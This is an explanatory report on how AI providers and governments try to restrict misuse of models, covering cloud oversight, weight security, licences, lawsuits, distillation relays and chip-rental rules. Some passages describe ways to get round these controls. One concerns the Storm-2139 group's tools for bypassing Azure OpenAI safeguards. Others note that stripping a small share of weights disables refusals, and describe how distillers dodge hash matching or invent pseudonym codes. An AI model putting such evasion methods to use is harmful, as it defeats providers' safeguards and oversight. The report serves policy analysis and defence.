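Microsoft stored the customer's data in its own data centres, so it could see more than Anthropic could, but it had promised not to look at the contents. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The journalists relied on leaked documents and on sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

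Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. That limitation doesn't explain why the company missed what the Guardian reported, because the data was on Microsoft's servers.

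Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain services, including some cloud storage and AI products, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He also said it had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

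Microsoft reached that conclusion by examining its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, without opening the ministry's files. A company can tell from such records that a customer stores an enormous amount of data in a particular country and pays for AI services, but not whether the data is phone calls or medical scans. Smith credited the Guardian with providing information that Microsoft could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

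Microsoft's obstacle was a privacy promise, not an isolated military network, so it might have been able to reserve a right to inspect data when it had strong evidence of abuse. A customer that encrypts its files and keeps the key could still hide their contents. Hospitals and companies would have good reason to dislike such a right, and so would a government that feared another government might make Microsoft use it. Without that right, Microsoft depends on leaks, and a customer with more discreet staff may escape notice.

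The announcement came 50 days after the first report. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon confirmed this. If the sources were right, the surveillance could continue with little interruption after Microsoft stopped providing the service. A customer can take stored recordings to another cloud company, but if its provider refuses it access to a hosted model, it has to find a new model.

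### Other suppliers and the cost of refusing

In all three cases the customer had somewhere else to go, although the evidence is of different quality.

| | Cursor | Pentagon | Israeli unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider could see | The change of owner, but not whether SpaceX kept its answers | Little or nothing on classified networks | Storage and services used, but not the contents |
| Other suppliers | Several, already built into the editor | OpenAI and other AI companies | Amazon, according to anonymous sources |
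| What the provider lost | Little, because access never ended | Billions of dollars, by Anthropic's estimate | Not disclosed |

The Pentagon found a replacement within hours of Trump's order in February, when OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Those limits may be weaker than the ones Anthropic wanted, because OpenAI relied partly on existing law and policy to define them. OpenAI would also face some of the same difficulty finding out whether the military kept to them.

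The reason for a refusal determines how much it matters if users switch to another company's model. OpenAI wanted to keep SpaceX from misusing its outputs, and that aim would not have suffered if every Cursor user had switched to Claude. Anthropic can also keep its own model out of autonomous weapons whatever other companies do. But if Anthropic hoped to prevent the military from building such weapons at all, one willing competitor is enough to defeat that aim. The same applies to Microsoft if it wanted to protect Palestinians from surveillance, and not only to avoid taking part.

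A refusal can still slow the customer down while it changes suppliers. Moving recordings to another cloud takes bandwidth and storage, while replacing a model means testing the new one on every task and rewriting the software around it. The Pentagon gave itself until the end of September to remove a product it had declared a risk in early March. Cursor would have needed far less time because its users could already choose other models from a menu. A customer that wants protection from refusals therefore has reason to use several models from the start, even if one is better than the rest.

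By its own account, Anthropic lost much more by refusing than the $200 million Pentagon contract was worth. It claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul. No court has confirmed this figure, and Anthropic has an interest in a high one. If the loss was at least $2 billion, the contract accounts for at most a tenth of it. The rest would have to come from contractors and other customers who left or never signed. A government can cause such losses because it influences many other buyers.

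Anthropic survived the loss and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A smaller provider that depended on defence contractors might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms. Microsoft made retaliation less likely by disabling only some services for one unit and continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel, but this left the ministry with most of what it bought from Microsoft.

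## Licences, leaked weights and lawsuits

Microsoft could disable the Israeli unit's services because they ran in Microsoft's own data centres. Someone who already has a model's weights, or a large collection of its answers, can keep using them without the provider's computers, so the provider can't stop them by closing an account. It has to rely on the holder to obey a licence, or find a court or government that can force the holder to comply.

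### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous online forum. Meta had reviewed the applicants individually, but anyone who had the weights could copy them.

Meta sent a takedown notice to GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, about a program that downloaded LLaMA's weights. Such a notice asserts copyright, and websites usually comply without waiting for a court to decide whether the copyright exists. Meta could get links removed this way but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Within weeks, programmers were running the smallest version of LLaMA on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had trained it on answers from an OpenAI model to make a chatbot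 called Alpaca.

That July, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The LLaMA leak shows how quickly a refusal can fail once one recipient shares the weights, but it is poor evidence of how much harm a leak could do now, because LLaMA was much weaker than today's models.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection against theft in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*.

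| Security level | Attackers the provider should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND recommended keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and preparing for dishonest employees. It thought protection against the most capable attackers would require much more investment over several years.

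Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits work because the files are large. Stealing two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 20 megabits a second, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic did not claim it could stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, so its protections were closer to RAND's third security level than its fifth.

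Such limits don't work against a recipient the provider has allowed to download the full weights, as Meta did with LLaMA. Anthropic avoided this risk with Mythos by giving partners access to a hosted model instead of the weights.

### Licences that exclude regions, uses and large hosts

A provider that publishes its weights can still attach conditions to them. Under Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask for separate permission. Meta also withheld the licence from European Union residents and companies based there, because Llama 4 could process images as well as text. Those people and companies could still use products that others had built on the model. Meta's use policy ruled out purposes such as weapons and espionage.

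Meta can enforce the 700 million limit fairly easily, because very few companies are that large and all of them have lawyers. The regional rule is much harder to enforce. A programmer in Lyon can get the files from a friend in Geneva and run them on her own computer, where Meta cannot detect the use.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, a use Meta had forbidden. Meta said it had not authorised the work, but it had no way to take the model back.

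The model's own refusals can't replace the licence either, because anyone who has the weights can disable them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites research in which removing 3% of a model's weights was enough to disable its safeguards.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, aimed its licence conditions at hosts, the companies that run a model on their own machines and sell access to it. According to technology investor Tunguz's blog, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Two days later, it released its flagship, GLM-5.3, under its own licence. This licence requires hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the flagship commercially.

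Meta's threshold counts users only at release, so a company that grows later does not need new permission. Z.ai's wording appears to cover a host that passes $10 billion years after release. Whether the review is really about security depends on how Z.ai conducts it. If Z.ai can set the standard case by case, it can use the review to turn away Amazon or Microsoft, or to negotiate a payment. Tunguz sees a commercial motive, with free use for small developers and a paid licence for large hosts.

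Z.ai's condition hardly limits who can use GLM-5.3, because a customer can go to a smaller host that needs no review, or download the weights. But a large host has a reason to comply even if it doubts that a court would enforce the licence, because it will probably want early access to Z.ai's next model.

### How long a refusal matters

Published weights also limit the value of refusing access to closed models. Once somebody publishes a model that does the same work as Claude, users Anthropic refuses can run it instead. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

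The gap between open and closed models still looked fairly small in 2026. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the leading American models. According to a Stanford report cited in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, the gap between top American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The Stanford report compares countries rather than open and closed models, but several leading Chinese companies publish their weights.

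A refusal can preserve a competitive advantage for much longer than it can keep others from getting a particular ability. Suppose open-weight models trail by four months, and Anthropic releases a model on 1 January that can find a certain kind of software flaw. Defenders have until about 1 May to repair those flaws before attackers can use an open-weight model to find them. After that, refusing access to the January model achieves little. But a refused company that wants the best programming tool is still four months behind on 1 May, because Anthropic has since improved its own model.

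An average can also mislead, because an open-weight model may match Claude on general tests and still be worse at hacking. The largest open-weight models require expensive hardware to run. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is harder to do with a hosted model.

Governments could widen the gap by discouraging companies from publishing weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could keep the next Kimi model in China, but people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it.

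### Whether terms of use are enforceable

Anyone who opens an account with Anthropic or OpenAI accepts terms that restrict resale and the use of the model's answers. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. They start with copyright, because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, even if that person never signed a contract.

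Providers probably own no copyright in their models' answers. They generally don't claim any, and some assign whatever rights exist to the user. A federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that US copyright requires a human author, which weakens any claim a provider might make. A user who contributed creative work is more likely to have a claim to an answer than the company whose model produced it.

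Whether copyright protects weights is less settled. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights may be purely functional, since they amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures. A provider could reply that its engineers made creative choices about the training data and methods, but it would then have to explain how those choices made billions of numbers a creative work. Companies can own copyright in the software that runs a model, but a distiller doesn't need to copy that software.

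Without copyright, the provider has to rely mainly on its contract, which state law governs. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law can override a state-law claim against copying something that copyright leaves free. Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 1996, an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence against a man who had bought telephone listings on a CD-ROM and sold access to them online, although copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022, an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found its contract claim too similar to a copyright claim.

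A provider that sued over distillation might therefore win in Chicago and lose in New York. It should have a better chance in a case about access. If a relay resells a Claude subscription, Anthropic can object to the use of its computers without claiming any right in the text they produce, but if a rival trains a model on Claude's answers, Anthropic has to object to the copying itself. Henderson and Lemley also expect terms that prohibit competition to fare worse than terms that prohibit harmful use, partly because of antitrust law.

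Even a valid contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose a relay pays someone in Kenya to open a Claude account, saves Claude's answers and sells them to a developer in Shenzhen. The account holder accepted Anthropic's terms, but the developer did not. Anthropic could sue the account holder for breach of contract, but that person may have earned only $30 and be unable to pay damages.

Two federal laws might fill the gap. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, so a claim under it again depends on what the provider owns. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, when it held that a police officer had not violated it by using a database he was allowed to search, even though his purpose was forbidden. By that reasoning, a customer who opens a genuine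 account and then trains a model on the answers may have broken only the contract. A customer who opened the account under a false name is in a weaker position, because the provider granted access to an invented person.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no model developer that had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order, only developers that had suspended accounts. They think the likely reason is that the legal case is weak, since companies this large can afford lawyers. Other possible reasons are that many rule-breakers are anonymous or live abroad, and that AI companies have trained their own models on other people's text without permission and would not want to argue in court that such copying is wrong.

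OpenAI had an unusually good opportunity to test its terms of use in court in 2026, after Musk admitted that xAI had violated them. The defendant would have been a wealthy American company, and OpenAI would not have needed to prove who broke the terms. OpenAI cited the admission as a reason to end Cursor's contract. So terms of use can help a provider justify stopping service, even if it would struggle to recover money for what the customer has already taken.

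Henderson and Lemley do not want courts to uphold all these terms, because they think many of them discourage honest research and let companies create something like copyright where the law grants none. They would rather legislators decide which uses are harmful and forbid those. San Francisco's city attorney took a similar approach in 2024 by suing the owners of websites that used open image models to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. The city did not need to own the models or show that anyone had accepted a licence.

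Under California's AI Transparency Act, covered companies must require licensees to keep their systems able to label AI-generated content. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. This gives revocation some force even after the licensee has its own copy. But the company still has to discover the change, and California would have trouble enforcing the requirement against a licensee abroad.

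### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected credentials that customers had accidentally exposed online. Members built tools to get round the models' safeguards and sold access to others, with instructions for producing forbidden content such as sexual images of celebrities.

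Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It named four of them in February 2025: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group generated thousands of harmful images. Microsoft also sued customers of the service, including three who had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules and were accused only of unlawful access.

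CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists the same six legal claims in the original complaint. Breach of contract is not among them. This fits Henderson and Lemley's argument, since a thief using someone else's key has made no agreement with Microsoft. The table compares the claims with a possible case against a relay that pays for its accounts.

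| Claim | What the law covers | How well it might fit a relay that buys accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorised access to computers | Less well than with stolen keys, because the provider accepted the account |
| DMCA | Bypassing technical protection of copyrighted works | Only if the relay defeats such a protection |
| Lanham Act | Misuse of trademarks and false descriptions of products | Well, if the relay sells a cheaper model as Claude |
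| Racketeering law | A pattern of certain crimes, including fraud | Possibly, if it uses stolen cards or false identities |
| Trespass to chattels | Interference with another's property, here computers | Uncertain, because the provider is being paid for the use |
| Tortious interference | Disrupting somebody else's contract | Possibly, if it persuades customers to break their terms |

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated about one another's identities in their online channels. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame their associates, and one sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users.

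Microsoft presents this reaction as proof of a powerful deterrent. The emails suggest that the lawsuit frightened people and produced useful leads, but they do not show how much the theft of access declined. By the end of February 2025, Microsoft had the injunction and the website but no judgment against the four people it had just named. It was preparing to refer suspects to prosecutors in the United States and abroad, and had dropped its civil claims against a suspect in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

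Microsoft also had to explain why a court in Virginia could judge people in Iran or Vietnam. It argued that the defendants had used web addresses ending in .org and .net, which are managed by organisations in Reston, Virginia, and had sent images through an Amazon computer in the state. In case those links were not enough, it also relied on a federal rule that lets a court count a foreign defendant's contacts with the United States as a whole.

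Winning that argument gives the court authority to decide the case, but it does not put the defendants or their money within its reach. The seizure worked because the group depended on a website that an American court could control. Similar orders could remove relays hosted in the United States or cut off web addresses that American companies manage. They would do less damage to the wider relay market, where operators use hundreds of networks and can replace a relay within hours. Repeated seizures might still drive customers away, because those who had paid in advance would lose their credit each time.

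### What governments can do about resellers

A government can punish people who have no contract with the provider. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers who sell American models to China. The resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and the messaging service Telegram, so investigators can find many of them, but making them stop is harder.

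Prosecutors could charge a reseller under the CFAA or with wire fraud (using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property). The strongest cases would involve stolen keys and payment cards. But Tremblay, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review* about state-sponsored hacking from China, says existing legal tools have had limited success and criminal charges have serious drawbacks. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a defendant who stays there is unlikely to face trial. An indictment can still make it risky for the defendant to travel or keep money abroad. That risk may matter more to the owner of a large account pool than to someone running one small relay.

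Just Security proposes gradually escalating measures against the companies accused of distillation, including the Entity List and economic sanctions. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American exports. Adding Moonshot to it would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not clearly forbid American providers from selling it access to a model. That depends on whether remote access counts as an export, a question the dispute over Claude Fable 5 left unresolved.

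Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could cover access more directly, because they can forbid Americans to provide services to a named person or company. A sanctioned relay operator could lose American hosting and payment services as well as its accounts with AI providers. Stablecoin issuers might also freeze its funds. But the government needs a name to put on the list, and many relay operators conceal theirs. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A defendant might argue that a model's answers qualify too.

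Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that in February 2026 the government took its first action under another sanctions law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The target was a Russian network that had resold stolen American hacking tools. The government was slow to use the law, which the president had signed more than three years earlier. The law should fit stolen weights well, because providers keep them secret, but it fits a relay poorly, because the provider gives the same kind of answers to every paying customer. Reasoning that a distiller extracts despite the provider's efforts to hide it falls somewhere in between.

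The Federal Trade Commission could treat distillation as unfair competition. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies, according to Henderson and Lemley. The commission would not need a contract with DeepSeek to bring a case, but it would still have to overcome the objection that companies may freely copy text nobody owns. It would also have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with few American assets.

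Congress could settle part of that dispute by making the conduct illegal. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced a House bill, H.R. 8283, to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. War on the Rocks, a national security website, published the objection that no technical measure can enforce a ban on distillation, because even a legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A ban could still deter companies that want to sell or raise money in the United States, but it would have little effect on a developer that does neither.

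The government has more power over Americans who supply the trade. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that existing law can stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Those firms have offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States. The government can similarly reach some parts of the relay market, including American hosting companies and payment firms. Most of these companies probably don't know which customers run relays, so prosecuting them for past sales would be difficult and often unfair. But once the government or a provider tells a host that a customer runs a relay, the host can't claim ignorance if it keeps the relay running.

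## Proposals for enforcement across companies

A hosting company can shut down a relay once it knows a customer runs one, but the evidence is usually spread among several companies. Anthropic may know which accounts a relay uses, while a cloud company may know where the requests come from and a payment firm may know who receives the money. Proposals to combine this information range from voluntary warnings between AI companies to laws that make data centres identify their customers. CNAS published the most detailed programme in June 2026. In November, the US government introduced customer checks for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

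### Sharing warning signs

Amazon's privacy promises may keep Anthropic from seeing distillation that happens through Amazon's cloud. Cloud companies also have less reason to look for it. CNAS points out that they profit from offering many companies' models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and don't depend on any one model staying ahead.

AI companies already share some information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director told a subcommittee about its system for sharing information on threats and named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members. Neither source gives the number of campaigns or accounts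 the companies have stopped this way.

CNAS wants the exchange to happen in real time and to include more companies. It bases this proposal on a database through which technology companies share digital fingerprints, called hashes, of terrorist material. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but the code does not contain the text.

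Suppose a distiller sends the same instruction 10,000 times a day to each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each company investigates only instructions it receives more than 20,000 times a day. None of them would investigate. If all three added the instruction's hash to a shared database each time they received it, each could see that the total was 30,000 without showing the others what its customers wrote.

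A distiller can avoid an exact match by changing one word, because that completely changes an ordinary hash. CNAS also wants companies to compare similar hashes, which requires a method that gives similar texts similar codes. But these codes reveal more about what a customer wrote than ordinary hashes do. Hashes of account details can be even easier to reverse. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds. A secret key would keep outsiders from doing this, but any member that held the key still could.

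Privacy law is one reason companies share so little. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. When Anthropic warns Google about a distiller, it may mainly be protecting Google, so the exception does not clearly apply. The Act is generally stricter about the contents of messages than about account records, and a hashed prompt is hard to classify because the company calculates it from the contents. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say that companies may share hashed prompts, though a court could still disagree. CNAS concedes that official guidance can clarify the exceptions but not widen them.

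Rivals that decide together whom to refuse can look like a cartel under competition law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added a legal exemption the next year. These rules do not clearly cover distillation, because a distiller can use an ordinary account without malware or a break-in. CNAS therefore asks for a similar statement about distillation.

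AI companies forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Beyond the legal risk, a shared list of people who broke that rule could cut a new American competitor off from every leading model at once. CNAS limits its proposal to distillation for foreign adversaries, but companies cannot tell from a suspicious prompt who will train a model on the answer.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. In the earlier invented example, Anthropic's test flagged 46,400 accounts, of which 19,400 belonged to innocent customers. Suppose all the flagged customers also use OpenAI. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's decisions, the 19,400 would lose both services. If OpenAI ran its own equally accurate test on the 46,400, it would flag 24,300 rule-breakers and only 388 innocent customers, provided the two companies made their mistakes independently. A match is therefore a much safer reason to investigate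 an account than to close it. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users from the exchange, but a company doesn't know that the customers it has wrongly flagged are legitimate.

CNAS also wants xAI to join the Forum, because a distiller can move to any company that isn't taking part. But OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to explain its detection methods to a company that has distilled its models.

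Under CNAS's plan, the National Security Agency would tell companies who is behind anonymous accounts and which networks relays use. A few of their employees would get security clearances to see information the agency could not declassify. CAISI would write guidance for smaller developers, leaving out details that would help distillers avoid detection.

### Stopping one user behind an intermediary

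Warnings between providers are less useful when the suspicious requests come through a lawful service with thousands of other customers. CNAS therefore proposes admitting American routing services such as OpenRouter to the Forum, but only to fight distillation. These services don't have to tell a provider who sent a request, but CNAS expects them to cooperate because they depend on continued access to American models.

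CNAS does not say what a routing service should attach to each request. The service could attach a stable pseudonym, a code that stays the same for each end user but does not reveal their name. It could calculate the code from the user's account number and a secret key.

Suppose a company sells legal research software for lawyers that uses Claude through Google's cloud, and one of the software's 2,000 users is secretly collecting Claude's answers for a distiller. The table shows what happens when Google tries to stop him.

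| | Without pseudonyms | With pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|
| What Google sees | Suspicious prompts from an account shared by 2,000 people | Suspicious prompts that all carry the code 7F3A |
| What Google can do at once | Slow or close the whole account | Block 7F3A |
| What the software company must do | Search its own records for the user | Look up 7F3A and close that user's account |
| What happens to the other 1,999 users | They lose access if Google closes the account | They keep working |
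| What Anthropic can learn | That a Google customer had a problem | The code to refuse if it appears on another route |

The ban works only while the user keeps the same code. If he opens a second account with the software company, he gets a new code unless the company recognises him by his identity document or payment card. He can also borrow a colleague's login, and Google would then block the colleague.

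A banned user would also get a different code in each product. To make bans follow him everywhere, all intermediaries would have to calculate the code from the same information with the same key. Google could then also follow each honest lawyer from one product to another and connect everything she had asked. Changing the codes every month would limit how much Google could learn about her, but bans would stop working each time the codes changed.

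A dishonest intermediary can invent codes. A relay could give each request a new code, or give 500 customers the same one so that they look like one busy programmer. An auditor could open several test accounts with the intermediary, check that each gets a single, stable code, and compare the number of codes with the number of paying customers. This should work with a registered software company, but a relay with an anonymous owner would ignore the request for an audit. The codes might still help the provider find relays, because an account without them would stand out if most lawful intermediaries used them correctly.

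Some customers run their own routing software, such as the open-source program LiteLLM. CNAS notes that in these cases, no separate company has records to share, because the person who runs the software also sends the requests. A duty to pass on pseudonyms would depend entirely on that person's honesty.

There is a precedent for making intermediaries keep records. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, published in January 2024, would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers, keep records for law enforcement, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the department relied on presidential orders from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the proposal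 appears never to have become a final rule.

The 2024 proposal applied to rented machines, so it probably would not have covered a company that resells answers from Claude. Extending it to such resellers would cover far more companies, many of them small. A cloud company can afford a department that checks documents, but a two-person software firm may have to pay an outside company for every check.

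Routing services have so far offered a much weaker measure. OpenRouter lets its customers restrict their requests to models whose developers allow distillation. This helps an honest customer follow the rules, but a distiller can leave the option off.

### Penalties for intermediaries abroad

CloseAI, a Chinese relay that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists "ban cost" among its operating expenses, according to CNAS. Closing a few more accounts won't stop an operator that budgets for bans. CNAS therefore recommends that several US government departments act directly against relays and foreign routing services.

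BIS would put operators whose systems had carried distillation traffic on the Entity List. Because an operator can close one company and open another, BIS would also tell American providers to look closely at any new intermediary that shared staff, payment channels or infrastructure with a listed one. The Treasury would warn banks about payments to relays, and diplomats would press governments where relays are concentrated to enforce their own laws. CNAS's scans found unusually many relay programs in Hong Kong and Singapore. Singapore's government may cooperate, but Hong Kong's is much less likely to.

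The Entity List alone would not clearly stop Anthropic from answering a relay's requests, so CNAS also wants a presidential order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government would first impose full financial sanctions on relay operators and forbid Americans to provide AI services to Chinese developers named in the order. If the developers continued distilling, it would impose full sanctions on them too.

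CNAS contradicts itself about how well this would work. It first says that such an order would overcome the limits of the Entity List. It later says that without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill still before Congress, neither measure could fully prevent American companies from processing requests from listed people and companies. The first statement is more convincing, because sanctions can forbid a service whether or not it is an export.

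The plan also assumes that the government can identify the operators. It should work best against a company like CloseAI, which advertises openly and has large clients, and worst against someone who runs a small relay under a false name. The plan could therefore lead to more small relays, as the risk of punishment in China has.

H.R. 8283, the House bill against distillation, would support these measures with a public list of companies involved in distillation and formal decisions on whether to put them on the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. A public list could influence companies that never read a sanctions notice, such as a European bank deciding whether to buy from Moonshot. But the list would need reliable evidence, and much of the current evidence comes from Moonshot's competitors.

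### Identifying who rents computing power

A company that has collected Claude's answers needs powerful chips to train a model on them, and a company with leaked weights needs chips to run them. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in other countries. A rule from BIS that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

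The rule requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

BIS measures the limit in "total processing performance", a figure based on how many calculations a chip can do and how precise they are. Nvidia's H100 chip scores 15,832 and the limit is 12 million, so the rule applies to 758 or more of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The table applies this limit to invented cases and leaves out the other licence requirements for chips.

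| Arrangement | H100 chips rented to Chinese companies | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One company rents from one data centre in Japan | 700 | No |
| Ten companies each rent 100 from that data centre | 1,000 | Yes |
| One company rents 400 from each of two linked data centres | 800 | Yes |
| One company rents 700 from each of three unconnected data centres | 2,100 | No, because each data centre is below the limit |
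| One company rents from a data centre in Texas | 5,000 | The rule does not apply |

The rule's text does not cover the Texas case because chips that stay in the United States have not been exported. The limit also allows someone with leaked weights enough chips to run a large model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, roughly the price of eight H100s. A company could therefore run dozens of copies of a model that size on 700 chips.

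Chip sellers have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. This avoids a weakness of Anthropic's checks, where a customer can give a false account of its owners and Anthropic has to disprove it. The data centre has a strong reason to answer because it wants more chips. An AI provider could put the same pressure on a software company that wanted its next model.

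Under the BIS interim final rule, responsibility continues after the chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through an intermediary, and that a data centre needs permission if it later rents enough of its chips to the restricted companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

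The rule may also cover some uses of models. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it requires a licence for using the rented computing power to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A Singapore firm that ran a published model for Chinese customers on thousands of chips might need a licence. An overseas data centre that unknowingly answered a relay's requests probably would not, because the rule depends on knowledge.

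In the same document, BIS formally abolished an export category for the weights of certain AI models, Morrison Foerster reports. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created the category in January 2025, and BIS had already said it would not enforce that rule. The government has thus dropped a control made specifically for weights while tightening access to the machines that could run a leaked model.

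BIS's authority to regulate rentals at all is in serious doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say computing services were outside its rules, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS could answer that its rule restricts the chips, which it clearly may control, and not the service. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips a data centre installed years ago.

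BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some rentals, in particular those where the restricted companies use more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review objects that data centres had good reason to think such business was legal. BIS now invites companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves, but few companies that dispute having broken it will want to do so.

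Nvidia's own policy is the closest thing to a trial. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the company will no longer sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of theirs to Chinese firms. A percentage limit is simple to state, but it lets larger buyers rent out more chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese firms and still comply with Nvidia's policy, although that is more than six times BIS's limit.

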